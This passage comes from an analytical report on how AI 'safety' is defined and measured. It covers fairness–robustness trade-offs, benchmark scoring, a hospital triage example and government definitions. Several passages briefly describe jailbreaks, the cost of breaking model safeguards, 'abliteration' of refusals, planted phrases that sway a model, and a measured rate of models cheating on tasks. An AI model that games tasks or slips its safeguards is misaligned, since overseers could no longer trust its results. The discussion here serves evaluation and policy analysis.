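Adversarial training protected the network much better against attacks on pictures of cars than on pictures of cats, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures far more for cats. The accuracy gap between the two classes on unaltered pictures grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. But the ratio of their error rates stayed at about six to one, with cats misclassified more often under both ordinary and adversarial training.

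Xu and colleagues explain the effect with a simple case in which one class is more spread out than the other and therefore harder to recognise. An attacker can push every picture a fixed distance towards the other class, so training a network against attack is like training it on classes that are closer together. The best boundary then moves towards the harder class and leaves more of its pictures on the wrong side. They prove that in this case adversarial training raises the error for the harder class and lowers it for the easier one.

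Later work has confirmed the pattern. Shah and colleagues examined 22 attack-resistant models and found that cats were the weakest class in 76% of the 17 trained on CIFAR-10. Models that resisted attack better overall tended to have larger gaps between classes. That could be partly arithmetic, because a gap measured by subtraction doubles if every class becomes twice as robust. *FERD* (2025) calls large differences between classes an inevitable result of making a model more robust. But *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several methods that narrow these differences, for example by giving harder classes more weight in training, and are meant to preserve most of the robustness.

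These results don't involve protected groups, so they show only that protection against attack can be uneven. *FairSAM* (2025) cites research in which some demographic groups were also more vulnerable to attack than others. At the hospital, the closest equivalent to the harder class would be patients whose urgent symptoms vary more from person to person. If group B has more of these patients, hardening the model against planted phrases could raise the group's miss rate above 10%, so the hospital should measure that rate again afterwards.

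Privacy can also conflict with equal treatment. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviewed five goals (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and accurate estimates of uncertainty) and, for the pairs he describes, found examples where pursuing either goal harmed the other. One example involves differential privacy, which limits how much a model can depend on any one person's record. The usual method caps each record's influence during training and adds random noise. The model tends to make larger errors on records from a small group, which would normally give those records more influence, so the cap reduces their influence more. The model then becomes less accurate for that group than for others.

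Some of Cresswell's examples are defences that help attackers. In one study he cites, all six methods of protecting a model against altered inputs made it easier to find out whose records were in the training data. He deliberately looked for bad interactions, so his review can't show how common they are.

A safety measure can also leave another problem in place without making it worse. Hofmann and colleagues' *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared how language models judged speakers of African American English and of standard American English. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models helpful and inoffensive, improved what the models said openly about Black people but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect. It is encouraging that the newer hiring models Gao and colleagues tested no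 longer favoured white names, but because the experiment varied names, a model could pass it and still mark down an applicant for dialect.

### When the criteria help each other

Lowering group B's miss rate improved the average and closed the gap, and researchers have done something similar with real medical images. *FairGen* (2026) describes a method that adds artificial images to the training data so that a model learns more about groups it serves badly. In one comparison, the method raised the AUC for male patients, which had been the lower of the two, from 0.71 to 0.74. The gap narrowed mainly because the model improved on the weaker group, not because it got worse on the stronger one.

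*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports smaller differences between groups with hardly any change in overall AUC. The method adds a penalty during training that targets the group with the worst errors.

These cases suggest that a conflict often comes from a particular method or data set. If a model is already as good as it can be with the available data, improving it for one group may require making it worse for another, but many models are not that good. A hospital that is told a fairer model will be less accurate should ask whether the maker has tried collecting more records from group B.

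Tian, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *DuetMoE* that two groups may have similar average results while individual patients within each group fare very differently. The triage model could miss 5% of urgent patients in each group and still miss 40% of those who speak little English.

### What a single safety score counts

Several organisations now publish one overall safety grade or score for each language model. One is MLCommons, an association of companies and academics that develops standard tests for AI. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of its benchmark of the same name. The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, which include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide, defamation, hate and unqualified professional advice. A panel of language models judges whether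 each answer breaks the rules for any hazard.

The overall score is the percentage of answers that break the rules, and the grade depends on how that score compares with a reference. The reference is the second-best-scoring openly available model with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's share |
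| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference's share |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's share |

Each hazard supplies a twelfth of the prompts, so a defamatory answer and instructions for a nerve agent count equally toward the overall grade. A chatbot that helped with every request for a weapon of mass destruction but answered all the other prompts properly would break the rules 8.3% of the time. If the reference broke them 10% of the time, the chatbot's overall grade would be Good, even though its separate grade for weapons would almost certainly be Poor.

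AILuminate does not test for bias or other hazards that, according to MLCommons, need longer context or repeated interactions. It also leaves out expert attackers. Medical advice passes if it comes with a suitable disclaimer, whether or not it is accurate. A chatbot that told someone with a bleed around the brain to lie down in a dark room could therefore pass, as long as it added that the person should consult a doctor.

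MLCommons' separate test for attacks, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, graded 39 systems with and without jailbreaks. Under attack, 29 dropped by one grade, six dropped by two, and four kept their grade. None got better than Good. An ordinary safety grade is therefore a poor guide to what a system will do when someone tries to get around its rules. This was an early version, and MLCommons warns that the models judging the answers make too many mistakes for high-stakes decisions.

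Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced another single score on 1 December 2026. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The index leaves out bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy because so much depends on context. These omissions make the score easier to defend, but a discriminatory model can still get the highest score.

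The weight given to refusing harmful requests can determine which model scores higher. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 80% and answers 95%. The first model scores higher only if refusals count for more than 70% of the total score.

### Whether safety is one quantity

A single score would do little harm if models that did well on one safety test did well on all of them. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked whether they do, using a method from educational testing that estimates a few underlying abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They gave 192 language models eight safety tests with 5,255 questions, and used the 134 models with complete results to look for abilities that the tests have in common.

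Across eight tests, one underlying ability explained 47% of the differences between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Models that did better on two of the main tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless requests that look dangerous, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. None of the tests was designed to measure discrimination, and none measured injuries in real use, so a set of tests that covered every meaning of "safe" would probably need more than three numbers.

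Even a test of refusal alone may measure several abilities. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), introduced at Stanford, combines five tests and, unlike AILuminate, covers discrimination. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited the four that deal with harmful requests, using results from 81 models. Models passed three of them 92% to 94% of the time, so those three do little to distinguish one model from another. For the fourth, HarmBench, the paper compared ways of predicting answers that had been held back. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer text and requests for copyrighted material had a prediction error of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best one that assumed a single ability. Two AI models with the same HarmBench score may therefore fail on quite different requests.

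### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score may also rise because models have become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. They gave each of 26 chat models one capability score, based on the main pattern in the models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. That pattern accounted for 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety test and their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one reverses the other.

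| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists them | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It does not fill gaps in the facts with stereotypes | −0.37 |
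| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on about half of the safety tests closely followed models' general ability, so a company could train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. On the bias test BBQ, scores on the ambiguous questions do not follow general ability, but scores on the questions that supply the missing facts do, with a correlation of 0.77. Ren and colleagues note that developers, including Google DeepMind, have reported results on this second set of questions as a measure of safety.

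The models in this study are old, and the correlations may be different now. But the table gives another reason to distrust a single score. As models became more capable, they avoided more misconceptions but also learned more that would help someone make a biological weapon. An average of those two results could stay the same even if both changed a great deal.

A test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful to a buyer. If a new triage model misses fewer heart attacks because it knows more medicine, patients are safer. Ren and colleagues were looking for problems that need special research because larger models won't solve them. The hospital is concerned with its patients, so whether TruthfulQA predicts mistakes in triage matters more to it than whether the test correlates with capability.

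### Three ways to decide

The hospital still has to choose a model. It could weight the results and add them up, require a minimum standard for each kind of safety, or ask for separate claims, each with its own evidence.

A weighted sum always produces a ranking, and it forces the hospital to compare harms that it might prefer not to compare. It works well when the same people bear all the losses and those losses are measured in the same unit, such as days in hospital. But a good result in one area can offset a terrible one in another, as with the chatbot that helps with weapons. A weighted sum can also hide a dispute about values inside a number such as λ.

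Minimum standards prevent that kind of compensation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes one for protection against misuse, made up entirely of defences that developers already use. FAR.AI also measured what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but breaking those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Companies can clearly meet a standard built from existing defences, but that doesn't show that the standard is high enough.

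Several minimum standards together may rule out every option. Suppose the hospital allows at most five serious injuries per 10,000 patients and a false alarm rate of at most 12%, in each group. The model as bought fails because of injuries in group B, and so does the version with group A's miss rate raised. The version with group B's miss rate lowered meets the limit on injuries but has a false alarm rate of 15% in that group. The hospital might then go back to the nurses, but they seriously harmed 5.25 patients per 10,000 in group A and 9 in group B, so they fail too. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how close each option came to meeting the standards, which the hospital now needs to know.

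Stewart and colleagues favour more specific claims, because decisions about safety often depend on one kind of behaviour that an overall score can't isolate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports each kind separately. For Gemini 4 Neon, it gives a 5.7% chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse, and an 8.0% rate of cheating on ordinary tasks. Separate results need not require much more testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate the three abilities they studied from 25 questions each, less than 2% of the full set.

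Separate claims can mislead if they are about different versions of a model. The triage model's maker could truthfully say that one version misses only 800 urgent patients a year and that the planted phrase has no effect on another. But the second version, which ignores the letters, misses 900, so no version does both. The hospital should insist that every claim is about the version it is buying, tested after the last change. Someone reading a list of claims can also easily overlook a missing one, and must still make the final decision.

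For the triage model, it seems sensible to set minimum standards for injuries in each group and for resistance to likely attacks, and to require separate evidence for each. The hospital could then use a weighted sum to choose among the versions that pass. The weighted sum would be unnecessary if further studies found that results on injuries, attacks and discrimination rise and fall together, but the evidence so far suggests otherwise. A survey of patients would help set the weights. If people in both groups gave similar answers about how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one injury, the hospital could defend using that number.

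Researchers could also test the three methods on buyers. They could take triage models whose injury rates are already known from several years of use and ask hospital managers to choose one, randomly giving each manager overall scores, lists of passes and fails, or the separate results. If the managers who saw the separate results chose models that injured as many patients as the models chosen by score, there would be little reason to make buyers read the longer report.

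## What governments and standards bodies have meant by safe

A government's definition of "safe" has wider effects than one a hospital chooses for a single purchase, because the government's can end up in laws, grant programmes and the remits of public bodies. If it leaves out a harm, there may be no money or inspectors to address that harm. Official definitions vary considerably, but officials often act on narrower definitions than the ones they wrote down.

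### What the official texts include

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), written for the summit it hosted that November, gives one of the widest definitions of AI safety. It defines the term as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental. The harms can be physical, psychological or economic, and can affect one person or the whole world. The summit's agenda was much narrower. It concentrated on the risks that people would misuse the most advanced models, for example in biological attacks, or lose control of them. The government left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international talks and to each country's own policies.

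The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used "trustworthy", rather than "safe", as its broad term. Its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists "safe", "secure and resilient" and "fair" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST uses "safe" in roughly the sense engineers do. Qi and colleagues note that NIST refers readers to transport and health care for lessons on safety, but to its own cybersecurity framework for security.

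The European Union's AI Act treats safety as one concern among several. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, a use is high-risk if it can pose serious risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", and discrimination falls under fundamental rights. The act therefore covers an unfair program for sorting CVs whether or not the program is considered dangerous. It also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, which would cover the hospital's model.

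The act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth covers AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, and takes effect in December 2026. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus added the ninth ban and postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

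The last two texts in the table come from researchers and bind nobody, though governments supported the first.

| Text | Physical harm | Attack | Discrimination | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK summit definition, 2023 | Yes | Yes, as deliberate harm | Not named, and left to other talks | Yes, the main focus |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Yes, under "safe" | Yes, under "secure and resilient" | Yes, under "fair" | No separate characteristic |
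| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, through cybersecurity duties | Yes, as a matter of fundamental rights | Yes, as "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Yes | Yes, as malicious misuse | Only if it counts as harm | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Yes, as one kind of harm | Yes, such as the removal of safeguards | Not a main topic | Yes, such as help with a pathogen |

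The texts differ most on discrimination. The column on attack combines two kinds, attacks on an AI system and attacks carried out with one. The contractor who edits the hospital's records attacks the triage model, while someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen uses AI against other people. British officials used "security" for attacks on AI systems in 2023 and mainly for attacks using AI in 2025.

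### The British institute before and after its new name

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute during the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defined AI safety as the summit had, but added social harms to the list. It defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attacks by malicious actors. The institute would work on both, and it planned to test for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards, loss of control, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. It did not intend to declare any system "safe", a word that Guide 51 also advises engineers to avoid.

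The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes a bias test in which researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend a career. For a teenager interested in French and history, the answer depended heavily on the parents' wealth.

| | Recommends diplomat | Recommends historian |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent parents | 93% | 4% |
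| Less affluent parents | 13% | 74% |

The researchers chose career advice because it could plausibly affect what someone later earns, which many earlier bias tests did not measure. This is a single example, and the institute said it did not intend its demonstrations for the summit as robust evaluations. Much of its other early work was about misuse and autonomy. For instance, it found that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

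On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected the institute's focus on how people could use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle said its work "won't change".

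Ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He wrote that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through a Fairness Innovation Challenge. In a letter published by UK Parliament (2025), he told a select committee chair that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" and thought it unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had taken out of the institute's scope.

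Kyle was partly right about continuity, because the summit had already left bias to others and bias was never the institute's main subject. But the launch announcement had included a promise to work on bias, and the institute had published some work on it, so the claim that nothing changed is hard to accept.

The new name also uses "security" to mean national security and protection from crime, which conflicts with the institute's own 2023 definitions. Under those definitions, using a chatbot to plan a fraud is a problem of AI safety, not AI security. The institute had therefore previously classed most of the risks Kyle listed in 2025 as safety risks.

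The AI Security Institute also kept the old word "safety". In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models' autonomy and their abilities in chemistry and biology, it calls itself an organisation dedicated to "AI safety and security research". In mid-2026 its staff published an exercise in finding security mistakes in cloud computing, and the institute issued a joint statement with Germany on advanced AI "safety and security".

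The institute continued some research on social harms after it was renamed, although ministers had ruled out a focus on bias. It found that language models trained to be politically persuasive became up to 51% more persuasive but also less accurate. In December 2025 it reported that nearly 10% of people in the UK used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week.

*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October (Rough, 2026), still uses the broad meaning. It cites the summit's definition as the government's interpretation and counts biased training data among the risks. Britain thus has a broad official definition of AI safety and an institute that works on part of it. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he dissolved the department that Kyle had said was dealing with bias, and moved the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

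### The American institute

NIST also had an AI Safety Institute, and people disagreed early on about its scope. In June 2025 the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The department told the new centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. The British and American institutes therefore ended up with similar priorities, though their names differ.

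Both sides of the dispute over the word "safety" could feel they had lost. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that the British renaming removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether tests can verify claims about AI safety, argues that there has been a shift away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. It says the names of the international summits reflect the same shift, going from "Safety" at Bletchley in 2023 to "Action" in Paris in 2025 and "Impact" in Delhi in 2026, though each change had its own cause. The second complaint fits Britain less well, because Kyle told Parliament that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this.

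### Gaps in grants, rules and reports

The effect of wording is clearer in smaller decisions than in the naming of an institute, and Qi and colleagues collected several. The US National Science Foundation ran a grant programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which covered how AI copes with rare events, unfamiliar conditions and human error but excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". A researcher who wanted to protect a triage model from a contractor with a grudge would have had to apply elsewhere, perhaps to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had a programme on defending AI against attack. The exclusion probably did more to move such work to another funder than to prevent it.

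The medical-device rules left a more serious gap. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required American manufacturers to manage risks under its quality rules. Risk management can cover attackers, but Qi and colleagues write that manufacturers had not been considering them. The FDA had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to do so. If the triage model's maker also left out attackers, it would overlook the odd phrase in clinics' letters.

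Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. None of the five referred to AI security. They think this is why such reports seldom systematically discuss models' vulnerability to attack. A word count is weaker evidence than a grant rule, though, because a company can pay people to attack its safeguards and call it safety testing. A better check would be to read the report for the attacks Meta tried and how often they worked.

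### One word for two ideas

The Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian word *bezopasnost* each mean both "safety" and "security". Qi and colleagues describe how this complicated cooperation on nuclear weapons. American officials often found it easier to share ways of preventing accidents than ways of keeping intruders out, because sharing the latter could expose weaknesses in their own systems. They therefore had to specify whether they were discussing safety or security, particularly in translation.

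The same could happen with AI, in either direction. The United States might propose an agreement on "AI safety" that it intends to include protection against attackers. Other countries' negotiators, used to separate talks on safety and security in other fields, might be surprised to find both in the text.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the single word also causes trouble among engineers within China. In one example, a carmaker claims that its driverless car has a safeguard for every hazard it has identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and installs an update that changes how the car perceives its surroundings. This is a security failure, but it undermines the carmaker's safety claim. If the documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards was complete, and not request a threat model or evidence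 that the update check works.

Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word used for protecting people and institutions, for security. This conflicts with the names of China's cybersecurity and data security laws and of many national standards, which already use *anquan*. Zhao would leave those names alone and start with new papers and textbooks, which could give both terms.

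The car example is hypothetical, and Zhao does not report a real review that missed an attack because of the word. Chinese researchers know the difference, as Zhao accepts, and China has separate standards for functional safety and cybersecurity. The word probably leads only to extra explanation and an occasional misunderstanding. Zhao's opening example, the renaming of the British institute, is also awkward. It shows that English has two words, but the institute kept studying many of the same risks after it swapped one for the other.

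French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but having both does not guarantee clarity. In aviation, *sûreté* means protection against attackers, while in the nuclear industry it means the prevention of accidents.

### Whether names lead or follow

A public body's name may affect its budget and remit. A researcher who studies unfair lending might apply for a job or grant at a safety institute but assume her work is irrelevant to a security institute, so over time the staff would come to match the name. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that Britain's change from "safety" to "security" also made it harder for people affected by AI to challenge decisions about it.

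Alternatively, politicians may decide what they want and then pick a name to match. The same paper supports this by dating the institute's shift towards national security to before the renaming, which formalised the shift. It also notes that the institute has no basis in legislation and that its scope changed for political rather than technical reasons. The American institute fits this explanation too. If names mainly determined the work, "Security" and "Standards and Innovation" should have led to different work, but both institutes concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons.

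The two institutes' names seem mostly to have reflected politics, but the wording of the grant programme and the device rules had direct consequences. The National Science Foundation's exclusion ruled out funding for some work, and the 2022 law imposed duties on manufacturers. A definition seems to change behaviour when money or a legal duty depends on it. Neither depended on Britain's 2023 definition, so the government could keep it while removing bias from the institute's focus.

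Spending records could test whether the new name caused the institute to do less work on bias. In 2023 the government promised to keep funding the institute's predecessor, a taskforce, at its 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. A breakdown by topic would show whether work on bias had shrunk before February 2025. If it had, the name came too late to be the cause. If it shrank only afterwards, the records would not settle the question, because Kyle announced the new name and the exclusion of bias on the same day.

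To test the effect of the name separately, a funder could send researchers the same call for proposals, with the same eligible topics, but title it "AI safety" for a randomly chosen half and "AI security" for the other half. If the "security" half sent in fewer proposals on discrimination, the name alone would have caused the difference. To test the effect of written duties, researchers could compare the security flaws in medical devices that went on sale before and after the 2022 law, ideally alongside similar products that the law did not cover.

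### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed a declaration on advanced AI at a meeting hosted by Emmanuel Macron, the French president. The Élysée published it in English as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in French as the *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The French title uses only *sécurité*, although the opening sentence of the French text asks for AI that is both *sûre* (safe) and *sécurisée* (secure).

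The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) deals with frontier models and covers the five senses of "safe" very unevenly.

| Meaning of "safe" | What the signatories agreed |
|---|---|
| No catastrophe | To focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control |
| Protected against tampering | To acknowledge the risk that people remove or get around a model's safeguards |
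| Hazards under control | To follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, to be able to shut models down, and to share warnings of serious incidents |
| Defensible in court | That laws should clarify who is responsible for "large-scale damages", including across borders |
| Non-discriminatory | Nothing |

The passage on safeguards mentions "abliteration", a way of editing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. The signatories want to deal with that risk without losing the benefits of models that anyone can download. The passage on responsibility aims to protect the people harmed and to give AI companies legal certainty. It covers only large-scale damage, so it would not help one patient whose heart attack the triage model missed.

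The plan to share warnings comes closest to the engineers' approach. It covers "material precursor signals" as well as actual harm, which could include the near misses that California's law mostly leaves out. But the signatories agreed only to recognise the value of better reporting and to explore whether they need a new mechanism for it.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's later list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine governments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The declaration sets no shared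 limits on risk. The companies promised to meet "rigorous safety standards", but each country's authorities will decide what those standards require and whether they cover discrimination.
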